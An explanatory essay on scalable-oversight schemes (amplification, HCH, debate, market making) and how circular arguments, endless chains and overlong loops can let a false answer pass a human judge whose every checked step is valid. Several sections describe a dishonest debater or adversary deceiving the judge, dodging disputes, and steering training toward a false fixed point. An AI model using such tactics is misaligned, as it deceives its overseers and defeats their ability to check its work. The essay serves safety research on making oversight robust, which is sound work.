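# Circular and endless arguments in AI oversight that breaks claims into parts

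## What does decomposed oversight assume about an argument?

Decomposed oversight is a way of supervising an AI system whose work no person can check as a whole. Someone splits a hard claim into smaller claims, a person checks those, and the results are used to judge the original claim. Researchers mostly propose it as a training method. The person's verdicts supply the rewards or examples the system learns from, so a flaw in the checking can become a flaw in the system.

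Decomposed oversight is meant for tasks that lack the usual training signals. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, list tasks that neither can grade: making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier, and managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't demonstrate good performance on these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge an attempt. Economic growth over the following years would be a fair measure of a policy, but a system learning from it would get that feedback very late. Splitting the task into parts solves this problem if each part is small enough for a person to handle and the parts add up to the whole. Whether they add up depends on the structure of the argument.

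### Adding eight numbers

Suppose a judge can do only two things: read one entry on a list, and add two numbers. The list runs 17, 4, 23, 9, 12, 31, 6, 8. An AI system claims that the eight numbers sum to 110. This is true, but the judge cannot check it directly. If she also has the claims that the first four numbers sum to 53 and the last four to 57, one addition tells her whether 110 follows. The same move works on each half, and then on each pair:

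- The eight numbers sum to 110, because 53 + 57 = 110.
- The first four sum to 53, because 21 + 32 = 53, and the last four to 57, because 43 + 14 = 57.
- The pairs sum to 21, 32, 43 and 14, because 17 + 4 = 21, 23 + 9 = 32, 12 + 31 = 43 and 6 + 8 = 14.
- The first entry on the list is 17, the second is 4, and so on to the eighth.

That makes fifteen claims. Seven of them need an addition each, and the judge settles the other eight by looking at the list.

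An *argument graph* shows each claim in an argument as a point, with arrows to the claims offered in its support. In this example, the claim about 110 has arrows to the claims about 53 and 57, each of those has arrows to two more claims, and so on. A *leaf* is a claim that the human can check without further subclaims. The leaves here are the eight claims about single entries. *Depth* is the number of steps on the longest path from the top claim to a leaf, which is three in this case.

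Depth depends on how one splits the claim as well as on how much work it contains. A judge could instead keep a running total, so that the sum of all eight numbers depends on the sum of the first seven and the eighth number, the sum of the first seven is split the same way, and so on. That argument also has seven additions, but its depth is seven. For a list of about a million numbers, halving gives a depth of 20, compared with about a million for a running total.

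The halving argument is a tree because each claim below the top supports exactly one other. Many arguments use the same claim more than once. For example, the claim that the whole list sums to more than twice its first four entries depends on the whole list summing to 110 and the first four entries summing to 53, since 110 is more than 106. The total of 110 also depends on the sum of 53, so two paths lead to that claim. This argument is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), a graph with arrows in which no path returns to its starting point.

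A stronger property, being *well-founded*, matters most to the judge. An argument is well-founded if every path down from the top claim reaches a leaf in finitely many steps. If a system asserts that the last four numbers sum to 57 and then stops, its argument has no loop, but the path ends at a claim the judge cannot check.

### Four ways of using the tree

HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is an idealized setup that nobody could run. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without limit. Each copy makes up its own subquestions, and sees the question it received and the answers that come back. On the list of eight, the top Hugh asks two copies for the sums of the halves and adds their replies, while eight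 copies at the bottom read one entry each. Nobody knows how much such an arrangement could do. A reader asked about ten levels of people, each with one day and ten queries, which comes to more than a billion people. Christiano guessed that a somewhat strengthened version of this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic.

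Amplification trains a model towards that ideal. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a human receives a question, asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then answers the original question. The model learns to give the human's final answer in one step, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. At first the model's answers are noise, so the human can correctly answer only questions that need no help, such as those about single entries on the list. Once the model has learned those, the human can use its help to answer questions about pairs, then fours, then all eight. Training fills in the tree from the leaves upwards, although no round splits a question more than once. The human supplies the subquestions, sees only the subanswers, and trusts them.

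One of the paper's experiments resembles the list. The model had to sum a function over every input that matched a pattern with wildcards. The decomposition set the first wildcard to 0, then to 1, and added the two results. This was repeated until each question was about a single input. These "primitive questions" received the correct answer directly. A hand-written program, rather than a human, split the questions. Christiano and colleagues say that such experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

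In debate, two AI systems break the claim into parts and the human only judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which both systems see a question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Suppose the first debater claims that eight numbers sum to 120, and supports this by saying the first four sum to 53 and the last four to 67. The judge adds these and gets 120, so the step holds. The opponent disputes the 67. The first debater splits it into 53 for the fifth and sixth numbers and 14 for the last two, which again adds up. The opponent disputes the new 53, and the first debater says the fifth number is 12 and the sixth is 41. The opponent disputes the 41, the judge looks at the sixth number and finds 31, and the first debater loses. The judge has done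 three additions and one look-up, instead of the seven additions and eight look-ups needed to check the whole tree.

The method works because if a total is false, the claimed count for at least one half must be false too. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below a huge bound. The opponent keeps naming the half-range with the false count until one number remains, and the judge tests that number. Irving and colleagues write that "a single path chosen by strong agents provides evidence for the whole tree". Beth Barnes, who ran trial debates between people while at OpenAI, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that one debater has a tree in mind and the other walks down it in search of a flawed leaf. The agents must be strong because, if the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge can treat it as evidence for the whole tree only by assuming that the opponent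 would have found a flaw if there were one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example. One debater writes a large change to a piece of software, and the other reviews it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a library, then to whether the version of the library in use matches its documentation. A person can check that last point without understanding the rest of the code. The scheme's appeal is that the judge has less to check, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) quantifies the judge's work as the number of queries the judge must make to the debate transcript. Any real judge has a *verification budget*, a limit on steps, queries or words.

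*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) drops the second debater. One model predicts what the human will end up believing about a question. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever argument will move the human furthest from that prediction. The first model then predicts again, and this repeats until the predictions stop changing. The human sees the adversary's arguments as they accumulate. If the first model predicts that the human will settle on 120, the adversary is rewarded for showing why the answer is 110. Once the predictions are stable, the predictor is the system that people use.

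Commenters on the post disagreed about how much the adversary has to show. One commenter pointed out that the human has no reason to believe a bare statement about half the list, so the adversary must lay out every addition. The transcript then grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas a debate grows only with the logarithm of that length. Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers to other questions. The adversary can then cite the predictor's 53 for the first four numbers and its 57 for the last four, and the human does one addition. If the predictor is already right about every shorter list, and the human listens only to arguments of this form, then 110 is the only prediction the adversary cannot attack. The base case of this induction is a single entry, which the human can look up. The repair is elegant, but the human now trusts answers that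 nobody has shown her how to check, much as in amplification.

### Who has to find the pieces

All of these schemes rely on some version of *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by answering easier ones. Rohin Shah distinguished two versions in an exchange with Abram Demski in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020).

The strong version holds that a human can either answer any question correctly outright or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer. The weak version holds that for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of decompositions in which the human can verify the answer at each leaf. At each point above the leaves, she can verify the answer by assuming the subanswers are correct, and she never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

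The judge of the eight numbers satisfies the weak version if she can add and look at the numbers. The strong version also requires her to think of halving the list or keeping a running total. The difference hardly matters for addition, but it matters a good deal for Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because many people can follow the proof but few would think to ask how to build a new prime from a finite list of primes.

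HCH and amplification need the strong version, because a human does the splitting in both. Debate needs only the weak one, but it also assumes that the debaters can find the tree. Shah argues that honesty then wins. The honest debater states the answer and the subanswers from the tree. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, and each dispute moves the debate one step closer to a leaf, where the judge rules for the honest side. Shah did not classify market making, but by the same test it seems to belong with debate, because the adversary, not the human, looks for the argument.

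Because debate leaves the search to the debaters, Irving and colleagues note, it can work even where it is superhumanly difficult to think of the right subquestion. To find the best holiday destination, a debate needs two moves if the judge can compare pairs of places: one side names a place and the other names a better one if it can. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of places. They add that debate loses this advantage if amplification also trains its questioner adversarially. Debate also demands more of the AI systems, which may not be able to meet that demand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe debaters who split an easy claim into subclaims so hard that the honest side cannot locate the flaw.

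Even the weak version, as Shah first stated it, is too strong. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If the answer is fish but no surviving evidence bears on it, then there is a correct answer that no tree supports. Shah agreed that debate would not produce "fish", and said that the honest reply is that the question cannot be answered from current information. So the hypothesis has to be about answers that somebody could justify. Shah also granted that it should probably require a finite tree, and that debates of limited length need a stronger version, in which every question has a tree of depth at most N. He wrote that this stronger version "is presumably not true".

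### Whether the pieces get smaller

This concession matters more than the choice between strong and weak, because every real judge has a limited budget. For decomposed oversight to work in practice, each claim must rest on claims that are smaller in some definite sense, and the judge must reach claims that need no further breakdown before the budget runs out. For a list of numbers, size is the number of entries. In the same discussion, the critic of Hubinger's repair argued that the induction succeeds because sums form a directed acyclic graph (DAG) that ends in a base case, but that in general nobody can guarantee that the adversary's arguments rest on smaller claims. Hubinger replied that the human should be able to ensure a DAG for any computable claim, at least in theory. The critic doubted that a human could do it in practice.

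The doubt seems reasonable outside arithmetic. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch how one might compare two designs for a public transit system. One subquestion is the likely construction cost of each design, and part of answering it is to find comparable projects and estimate *their* costs. That is a smaller question if those projects' accounts are available, but without them it is the same kind of question about a different project.

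Requiring every subquestion to be smaller than the question it came from would be too strict, though. In one of the same paper's experiments, the model had to find shortest paths through a graph, and the decomposition for "what is the first vertex on the path from x to y?" begins by asking the model the same question. It then checks the reply against the graph's edges and, if it has two usable candidates, keeps the closer one. Training still succeeded, probably because each pass brought in facts from the graph itself, so the model's earlier answer was never the only support for its next one.

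Without such outside facts, the assumption can fail in two ways, and the list of eight numbers shows both. A system could say that the numbers sum to 120 because the first four sum to 53 and the last four to 67. It could then say that the last four sum to 67 because the whole list sums to 120 and the first four to 53. The arithmetic in both steps is correct. This is a *circular argument*, in which some claim is among its own direct or indirect supports. Or the system could say that the numbers sum to 120 because they would still sum to 120 with a zero added to the end of the list, which holds because they would sum to 120 with two zeros added, and so on. No claim repeats, and the judge can confirm each time that adding zero changes nothing. This is an *unbounded chain*, a line of support that never reaches a leaf, or reaches one only beyond any depth the overseer can check. Demski worried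 about this second kind of failure in debate, where a dishonest player could use argument trees that are "flawless but non-well-founded".

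## How can a loop make a false answer look supported?

Hubinger's repair to market making lets the adversary quote the predictor's answers to other questions, which the human accepts without checking. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, the critic of this repair used a small subtraction problem to show how it can go wrong.

### Eight minus five

Suppose the predictor answers "What is 8 − 5?" with 2. To support this, the adversary points out that the predictor also answers "What is 2 + 5?" with 8. The human finds this step valid, because if 2 + 5 is 8, then subtracting 5 from both sides gives 8 − 5 = 2. Later, the question is 2 + 5, and the adversary supports the predictor's answer of 8 by pointing out that the predictor answers 8 − 5 with 2. The human finds this step valid too, because adding 5 to both sides of 8 − 5 = 2 gives 8 = 2 + 5. She has checked every step and found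 no mistake, but both answers are false.

Anyone can take 5 from 8, but the critic asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the human can check the algebraic manipulation but not the equation itself. She can then establish only that the two claims are equivalent. They are either both true or both false, and she has no information about which.

The same loop would support any answer. If the predictor said that 8 − 5 is 40, the adversary could cite 40 + 5 = 8, and then cite 8 − 5 = 40 to support it. The loop also works for the true answer, where 8 − 5 is 3 because 3 + 5 is 8, and 3 + 5 is 8 because 8 − 5 is 3. So a judge who discovers a loop has learned only that this argument gives her no reason to believe the answer, which may still be true.

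### One hundred plus one hundred

The critic added that amplification could have the same problem. Later in the thread, a commenter worried that loops would break the connection between debate and HCH. Anyone who trusted HCH could also trust debate if debaters could only argue along the tree of questions that HCH would use, but a clever debater with a circular argument is not using such a tree. Someone replied that HCH also has short loops.

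The example in that reply is a chain of three people, each able to consult only the next. The first person receives the question "What is 100 + 100?" and a budget of 3. She asks the second person "What is 2 × 100?" and passes on a budget of 2. He asks the third person "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 1. The third person says 150, the second gives the same answer to the first, and the first reports that 100 + 100 is 150.

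The first person reasons that 100 + 100 equals 2 × 100, so the two questions must have the same answer. The second person reasons the same way in reverse. Neither makes a mistake, but the third person guesses and gets the answer wrong. The first two receive only a number, so they can't tell that it was a guess.

One might expect a larger budget to help, but it doesn't. With a budget of 1,001, a thousand people rephrase the question and one person guesses. The comment notes that the answer stays the same however large the budget grows, as long as people keep splitting the question in this way. (With an even budget the last person receives "2 × 100" instead of "100 + 100", so this assumes that the guess there would also be 150.)

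### Two unknowns and one equation

The trouble is easier to see in algebra. Let x be the answer to "What is 100 + 100?" and y the answer to "What is 2 × 100?". The people in the chain apply two rules:

- x = y
- y = x

These are the same equation written twice, so they put only one constraint on two unknowns. A *fixed point* is a set of answers in which each agrees with the answers it comes from, whether or not they are true. Setting x and y to the same number always gives a fixed point here, whether that number is 150, 200 or −7. If somebody in the chain adds 100 and 100 directly, that supplies a leaf, x = 200, and y must then be 200 too. Without the leaf, the procedure gives no reason to choose 200 over any other number.

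A correct answer to one of the two questions also doesn't fix the wrong answer to the other. Say a table has an answer to every question, and a person answers each question again, looking up any subquestions she likes in the table and writing her answers in a new one. She answers 100 + 100 by looking up 2 × 100, and 2 × 100 by looking up 100 + 100. If the old table has 150 for both, so does the new one. If it has 150 for 100 + 100 and 200 for 2 × 100, the new table has them the other way round, the next table swaps them back, and so on forever.

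Some loops are harmless because they shrink an error, whereas x = y leaves it the same size. Suppose the rules were instead x = 100 + y/2 and y = x. The only solution is 200, and a starting guess of 150 leads to 175, then 187.5, then 193.75. Each trip round the loop halves the error because only half of the previous answer carries over, and the 100 comes from outside the loop. The shortest-path experiment by Christiano and colleagues probably worked for a similar reason.

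Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. He wrote in the comments on *AI safety via market making* that amplification also requires the human to split problems into subproblems that are actually smaller. Otherwise HCH can have many fixed points instead of one, and whatever mechanism selects among them could have "quite a lot of power over the final result".

He didn't say what that mechanism might be. In the chain of three people, it is the last person's guess. In amplification, it would presumably be the untrained model's first outputs and accidents such as the order of the training questions. In market making, the adversary has some influence because it chooses which of the predictor's answers to quote. Random noise would make the result arbitrary. A capable system that could influence the choice would be more worrying, because it could steer the human to an answer of its choosing while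 every step she checked was valid.

### How training could settle on a false answer

Training could also reach a false fixed point without any system trying to deceive anyone. The simplest version of market making deals with yes-or-no questions. Let p be the predictor's current probability that the human will end up saying yes, and q the probability that the human actually settles on. The predictor's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

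−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. The adversary's loss is −|p′ − p|, where p′ is the predictor's next probability, so the adversary does best by moving the prediction as far as possible. Neither formula mentions whether the answer is true. The truth can affect training only through q, which is to say through what the human comes to believe.

Suppose again that the human can't do the subtraction, and the question is "Is 8 − 5 equal to 2?" The adversary shows her that the predictor gives 8 for 2 + 5, she checks the algebra, and she becomes 95% confident that the answer is yes. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 95% then has a loss of about 0.2, while a prediction of 1%, which is much closer to the truth, has a loss of about 4.4. Training therefore pushes the predictor towards the false answer. When the question is whether 2 + 5 equals 8, the adversary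 can quote the predictor's newly confident answer about 8 − 5, and training reinforces that false answer too, which is the other half of the loop.

The adversary is rewarded for starting this process because its loss measures only how far the prediction moves. If the predictor is right about 8 − 5 but wrong about 2 + 5, the adversary can move the prediction for 8 − 5 a long way by quoting the wrong answer to 2 + 5. One error can thus spoil a correct answer elsewhere. This is what the critic meant by "bad gradients", which are adjustments that make the model worse. The adversary can point to garbage from the predictor, and the human gives feedback as though it were correct.

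Amplification can make a false answer look supported even without an adversary. Suppose the untrained model answers 150 to both "100 + 100" and "2 × 100". The human answers each question by asking the model the other one, gets 150 both times, and the model learns 150 for both. According to Barnes on AXRP (2021), each round of training imitates a deeper tree, but in this loop every tree has the same guess at the bottom. The loop contains no answer that the human could give without help, unlike the example of the list of eight numbers, where the model began by learning such answers.

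### Does correctness spread upwards?

Another commenter thought that training would tend to escape such loops. Suppose the adversary has convinced the human of a false sum by quoting a wrong answer from the predictor, perhaps with a subtraction like the one above. In the next round, the adversary gains by overturning its own argument. It can say that the last number on the list is 12 and the predictor puts the sum of the others at 143, so the total is 155. This argument adds to the sum of a shorter list, whereas the false one subtracted from the sum of a longer list. The human should find the addition more convincing, especially if she knows that a partly trained predictor is more likely to be right about simpler cases. Correctness would then "creep up" from short lists to long ones.

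This seems convincing for arithmetic. When two arguments conflict, the human can believe the one that rests on the shorter list, even if she can't do the sum herself. But she has to supply this rule, because nothing in the two loss formulas favors short lists. If she gave both arguments equal weight, the adversary could keep moving her back and forth between them.

The predictor also has to be right about the short cases often enough. In a different comment in the thread, someone asked whether correct answers would get a lower loss if the predictor were right only some of the time, since a long recursion gives it many chances to go wrong. For example, if the predictor is right about each half of a list 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about both halves only 81% of the time. The human's feedback on the whole list is then less reliable than the predictor's answer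 about either half.

The reply is much weaker outside arithmetic, as the commenter who made it admitted, because there may be no obvious sense in which one case is simpler than another. The critic said this had been the main point all along, and that a non-arithmetic example would have made it clearer.

The question of whether liberal democracy is a good idea could serve as an example. Elsewhere in the comments on *AI safety via market making*, a commenter with a different purpose imagined somebody asking an educated person this in 1690. The commenter observed that people are still confused about it, partly because they don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops bad ideas from spreading under free speech. An adversary might argue that voters can be trusted because open debate weeds out bad ideas, and that open debate weeds out bad ideas because voters can be trusted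 to reject them. Each step sounds reasonable, but a judge who wanted to believe the argument that rested on the simpler question would have no way to choose, because each claim rests on the other.

### Can another argument break the loop?

The critic also suggested that the problem might not matter. A true claim can be argued for in a huge number of ways, and the predictor is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer in all of them. Since a false answer has to hold up in every one, the predictor should eventually settle on the truth. The critic wasn't sure about this and wanted to see experiments, and Hubinger agreed that results would be interesting.

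Arithmetic is again a favorable case for the reply. If the predictor gives 8 for 2 + 5, the adversary can argue, without using subtraction, that 2 + 5 must be one more than 1 + 5. If the predictor then gives 6 for 1 + 5, the human gets 7 for 2 + 5, and the loop is broken. The false answer survives only if the predictor gives 7 for 1 + 5. By the same argument, it must then give 6 for 0 + 5, which the human knows is 5. In terms of the two unknowns, each new route adds an equation, and one equation that ties the loop to a leaf is enough to fix the answer.

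The reply depends on the routes being able to fail separately. But all of the predictor's answers come from one model trained on the same person's judgments, so a predictor that overrates the power of open debate will probably do so whichever route the adversary takes. Questions about democracy also have no equivalent of 0 + 5, where everyone can see that the answer is wrong.

It also assumes that the adversary will bring up the argument that breaks the loop. Hubinger thought that a misleading argument might convince the human for a while, but that the adversary would eventually have no incentive to use it if a further argument would change her mind back. The critic's counterexample uses a large number of coin flips. The human can look at one coin at a time, and she estimates the number of heads by adding half the number of unseen coins to the heads she has seen. Each coin the adversary reveals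 therefore moves her estimate by one half. If the predictor gave the true count from the start and never changed it, the adversary would get no reward. The adversary does better by revealing a random coin some of the time and saying nothing otherwise, because the predictor can't tell in advance which coins the human will see. So training may never reach the state in which the human has heard everything relevant and accepts the true answer.

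Hubinger objected that market making requires a *myopic* adversary, one that considers only the effect of its current argument, while this adversary also takes into account how its own habits have shaped the predictor. He proposed a training procedure that gives no incentive for a non-myopic adversary, with extra checks on the models' internal workings, but said it was still unknown whether this would work. If it doesn't, the human might never hear an argument that would break a loop, even if one exists.

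### What the judge sees

Suppose a debater argues that 8 − 5 is 2 because 2 + 5 is 8. The opponent disputes the second claim, and the debater defends it by saying that 8 − 5 is 2. The opponent only has to point out that the same claim now appears twice in the transcript, and the judge can confirm this without doing any arithmetic.

Debate shows the judge an entire path down the argument, so a debater can expose any loop short enough to fit in the transcript. For this reason, the critic leaned towards thinking that debate could handle circular arguments, but was "pretty unsure, having barely thought about it". The critic thought that amplification and market making lack this safeguard.

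In HCH, each person sees only her question and the replies to her own subquestions. The third person in the chain doesn't know that the first received the same question, so nobody can notice the loop. Amplification has the same problem, and the loop is even harder to notice there because the model may have learned its answer in an earlier round of training. The human sees the answer 150 but not the exchange that produced it.

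The human in market making sees more than this, because the adversary's arguments accumulate in front of her. But when the adversary quotes a prediction, the quote doesn't include the reasons for it. The transcript about 8 − 5 includes the predictor's answer to 2 + 5, but the argument that leads from 2 + 5 back to 8 − 5 is in the transcript for a different question. A later argument could point out the loop. Hubinger also suggested that the adversary could attack an argument by quoting the predictor's answer to whether the human should be convinced by it. That might work, but the human would have to trust another answer she can't check.

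Debate's advantage depends on the opponent objecting. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski considers what happens if every argument, honest or not, has some reply that will at least initially convince the judge. In the version of debate he analyzes, honest play is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it, but there may be many other equilibria. A player who isn't sure that the opponent is honest may do best to resign early instead of risking a misleading reply. A visible loop could then go unchallenged. Demski has a related concern about the standard account of debate, in which the judge accepts claims about large computations until someone disputes them. A judge who follows that rule would treat the opponent's silence as support for the loop.

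## How can an argument be too long ever to be checked?

An opponent can expose a short loop by pointing out that the same claim appears twice. This doesn't work against the flawless but endless argument trees that worried Demski, because they need not repeat a claim. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he wrote that a dishonest player would have a reason to use such trees even against an honest opponent, to avoid losing. His example was a dispute about 2 + 2.

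### Two plus two is five

Player 1 says that 2 + 2 is 4 because 1 + 3 is 4. It gets 1 + 3 by moving 1 from the first number to the second, which leaves the sum unchanged, so the step is sound. Player 2 says that the answer is 5, arguing that 2 + 3 is 6 and that 2 + 2 must be one less.

Player 2's step is valid too, because if 2 + 3 were 6, then 2 + 2 would have to be 5. But 2 + 3 is not 6. Player 2 can defend that false claim in the same way, by saying that 2 + 4 is 7, and defend that by saying that 2 + 5 is 8. As with 8 − 5, the example only works if the judge can confirm each step but not the sums. Suppose she can count up and down by one and knows how to add zero, but can't otherwise add.

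Every claim in this chain has the form 2 + n = n + 3. The correct rule is 2 + n = n + 2, so each claim is wrong by one. The judge checks only that the sum goes up by one when n goes up by one, which is true of both rules and would also be true of 2 + n = n + 40. A chain of N steps has N + 1 sums but only N equations between neighbors, so a chain of any length needs one more equation to determine the sums, and only a leaf can supply it.

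Two steps toward smaller numbers would be enough to refute Player 2. If 2 + 2 were 5, then 2 + 1 would be 4 and 2 + 0 would be 3, but the judge knows that 2 + 0 is 2. Player 2 moves toward larger numbers instead, and after a thousand steps it is defending the claim that 2 + 1,002 is 1,005. The judge has approved every step but is further than ever from a sum she knows. Player 1's method reaches a sum she knows on its second application, which turns 1 + 3 into 0 + 4.

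### Objecting without naming a mistake

In Demski's example, Player 1 asks which assumption is wrong, and Player 2 replies that it doesn't know. Player 2 says that Player 1 may have a huge argument tree that would take a long time to examine, but that Player 2's own argument shows something in the tree must be wrong. It adds that if Player 1 thinks it is always possible to name the false assumption, Player 1 should name the one in Player 2's argument. In the standard account of debate, Player 2 would instead have to dispute one of Player 1's subanswers or concede, and it would lose either way because the subanswers are all true.

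An honest player might well say the same, because someone with a short, sound proof that a claim is false may have no idea where a thousand-page argument for it goes wrong. The judge therefore can't treat a failure to name the mistake as a concession, and Demski said he would tell her this if he were Player 2. If she agrees, the debate moves to Player 2's tree. Player 1 can then dispute 2 + 3 = 6, 2 + 4 = 7, 2 + 5 = 8, and so on, without ever reaching a leaf.

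Player 1 could ask how long Player 2's argument is, and an honest answer would badly damage Player 2's case. Suppose Player 2 says its chain ends after a million steps. Player 1 can then skip to the end, where the claim is that 2 + 1,000,002 is 1,000,005. If that claim is a leaf, the judge can check it and Player 2 loses at once. So Player 2 has to keep Player 1 from reaching the end. Demski noted that if debates are finite but of unknown length, Player 2 can claim a size so large that the contradiction is hard to uncover. Player 2 might also avoid the question by spending its turns on other parts of the argument.

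Shah preferred rules that require each player to go into the parts of the other's argument. He thought that a player who builds its own case instead is in effect admitting that the other's argument is sound. Demski replied that the rules Shah had linked to did not prevent this, because they let the dishonest player choose which objection the debate pursues. Shah proposed exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work, and Demski agreed that this would not be hard to arrange.

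Parallel exploration would settle the dispute about 2 + 2, but only because Player 1's argument is short. After two steps, Player 1 has reached 0 + 4, while Player 2 is still going up. If both arguments are unfinished when time runs out, the judge has two sets of valid steps and no leaf in either.

### Arguments that look the same from above

Demski, posting as abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, had already listed several ways for a dishonest player to keep the judge from reaching a false leaf. Three of them involve arguments that are too long:

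- An endless chain never reaches a leaf. Player 2's defense of 2 + 2 = 5 is one.
- An overlong chain does reach a leaf, but only after the judge's budget has run out. Player 2's chain would be like this if it stopped at 2 + 1,000,002 and somebody could count out that sum.
- A long loop comes back to an earlier claim after the transcript has ended.

Player 2's chain turns into a loop if the players argue about a clock. Suppose one of them says that two hours after 2 o'clock it is 5 o'clock, because two hours after 3 o'clock it is 6 o'clock, and so on around the dial. The twelfth step returns to the claim about 2 o'clock, and the opponent can point this out. If the debate lasts only ten steps, the opponent has no repeated claim to point out.

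A very long loop can be as hard to catch as an endless chain. If a debate limits each claim to a hundred characters, only finitely many claims are possible, so a chain that doesn't end must eventually repeat a claim, which makes it a loop. But 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^143 strings of that length. Even if only a minute fraction of them make sense, the first repetition could come after more steps than any real debate could cover.

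Outside arithmetic, the judge may also be unable to tell these arguments from a sound one. Suppose a review article says that a food additive is safe and cites another article, which cites another, and so on. The judge has time to follow ten citations. Each article she opens does make the claim, and each cites a further article for it. There are several possibilities for the eleventh:

- It reports a careful experiment that found the additive safe. The argument is sound, and one step longer than her budget.
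- It is followed by a hundred more citations, and the last article reports an experiment that found the additive harmful.
- It cites the review article with which she started.

If the library were infinite, a chain could also be endless. The judge has read the same ten articles in every case, so any rule based only on what she has read must give the same verdict each time. If she rejects arguments that haven't reached a leaf, she rejects the one that rests on the careful experiment, but if she accepts them, she also accepts a claim that nobody tested. With time for an eleventh article, she could recognize the sound argument, but she would have the same difficulty with arguments of twelve steps.

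Demski came to a similar view about debate as a whole. In a later edit to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he conceded that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a human judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah suggested assuming that a convincing dishonest reply doesn't always exist. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that such replies may always exist but are harder to find during training.

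Skipping to the end, which would defeat an overlong chain, works much less well when an argument branches. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that checking is limited even when the checker sees the entire argument tree, can choose which leaves to look up, and has help from an honest debater. Suppose that every claim in the tree requires both of two subclaims to be true, and that the tree is 20 steps deep. It then has 1,048,576 leaves, and a single false one is enough to make the top claim false. However the checker chooses a thousand leaves to look up, some version of the tree with a false top claim changes its chance of accepting by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result assumes that the leaves are all different questions, and that the only way to learn the answer to one is to ask the human.

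Endless arguments fall outside this theorem because Li and colleagues study trees of a fixed depth. Their debate protocol also fixes the number of rounds in advance. After the last round, the human judges the remaining claim, and her answer decides the debate. In ten rounds, Player 2 would get from 2 + 2 = 5 to 2 + 12 = 15, and it would lose if the human could check that claim. The protocol assumes that she can, and this assumption, not the rules, deals with endless chains.

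### Shah's proof and the word "eventually"

Shah claims that an honest first player always wins a debate of unlimited length, so his case for honesty needs unlimited time but not a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the correct answer has a finite tree that a human can check, as in the weak version of factored cognition, and that the honest player knows this tree.

The honest player always answers from this tree, so each dispute moves the debate one step down it. If the tree has depth D, the players reach a leaf after at most D disputes, and there the judge sees that the honest player is right. Honesty is then an equilibrium policy for the first player, since no policy can do better than always winning.

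Shah gives a similar argument for debates in which both players answer at the same time. An honest player in these debates has at least an even chance of winning. Neither player can guarantee itself more than that, because the game is symmetric and one side's gain is the other's loss.

A length limit can end an argument before it reaches a claim the judge can check. If the limit is N disputes and the tree is deeper than N, the opponent can keep choosing the subanswer with the longest path beneath it. At the limit, the honest player has made only true statements, but the judge can't confirm the last one. For example, suppose the players disagree about the sum of a million numbers and the limit is 30 disputes. An honest player who halves the list each time reaches a single entry after 20 disputes and wins. One who uses a running total still has nearly a million steps left after 30.

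There may be no shallow tree for an honest player to find. Shah said that for some questions the tree would exist but be super-polynomially deep, meaning that its depth grows faster than any fixed power of the question's size. He called the problem with finite debates a computationally bounded version of the problem of whether arguments terminate.

Demski had a different objection that applies even without a limit. According to the proof, the opponent must dispute a subanswer or concede, but Player 2 did neither. Demski accepted the proof with the added assumption that the debate must go into the first player's claims. He was also willing to accept it for truly infinite debates if players can't keep dodging questions.

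The proof also leaves open what happens when the *first* player is dishonest. If that player says that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends it with the endless chain, an honest opponent who follows the chain never reaches a leaf, and a debate with no length limit never ends. Shah agreed that he needed some assumption to rule this out. He wrote that honesty is the only equilibrium when every argument ends within the length of the debate. If no argument ever ends, dishonest players always have a reply too, so dishonesty is also an equilibrium. If most arguments end quickly but some go on forever, honest strategies usually do better, but a dishonest one can sometimes do just as well.

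If the players know the limit in advance, a player can also save an indefensible claim for the end, when nobody has time to attack it. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski proposed ending debates at random instead. This would make it harder to time a bad claim, but it would do little against the 2 + 2 = 5 chain, because the judge approves each of its steps no matter when the debate stops.

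### Three reasons for hope

The critic who raised the problem of loops in the comments on *AI safety via market making* admitted that an opponent can't expose a loop longer than the transcript. The critic hoped that some combination of three things would still protect debate. The dishonest player might get only a stalemate, since neither side can refute the other. Most questions people care about might need only fairly short debates. And a dishonest player with an overlong loop might lose to an opponent who says early on that "this debate can't be decided in the time allotted". Another commenter didn't see why any of this should make anyone optimistic rather than pessimistic.

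A stalemate is better than a false win if the goal is only to avoid acting on a wrong answer, but it works much less well as a training signal. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player with a false answer that would lose an honest exchange can raise its score from −1 to 0 by making its argument too long to check. This lowers its honest opponent's score from 1 to 0. Both players then get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the true answer.

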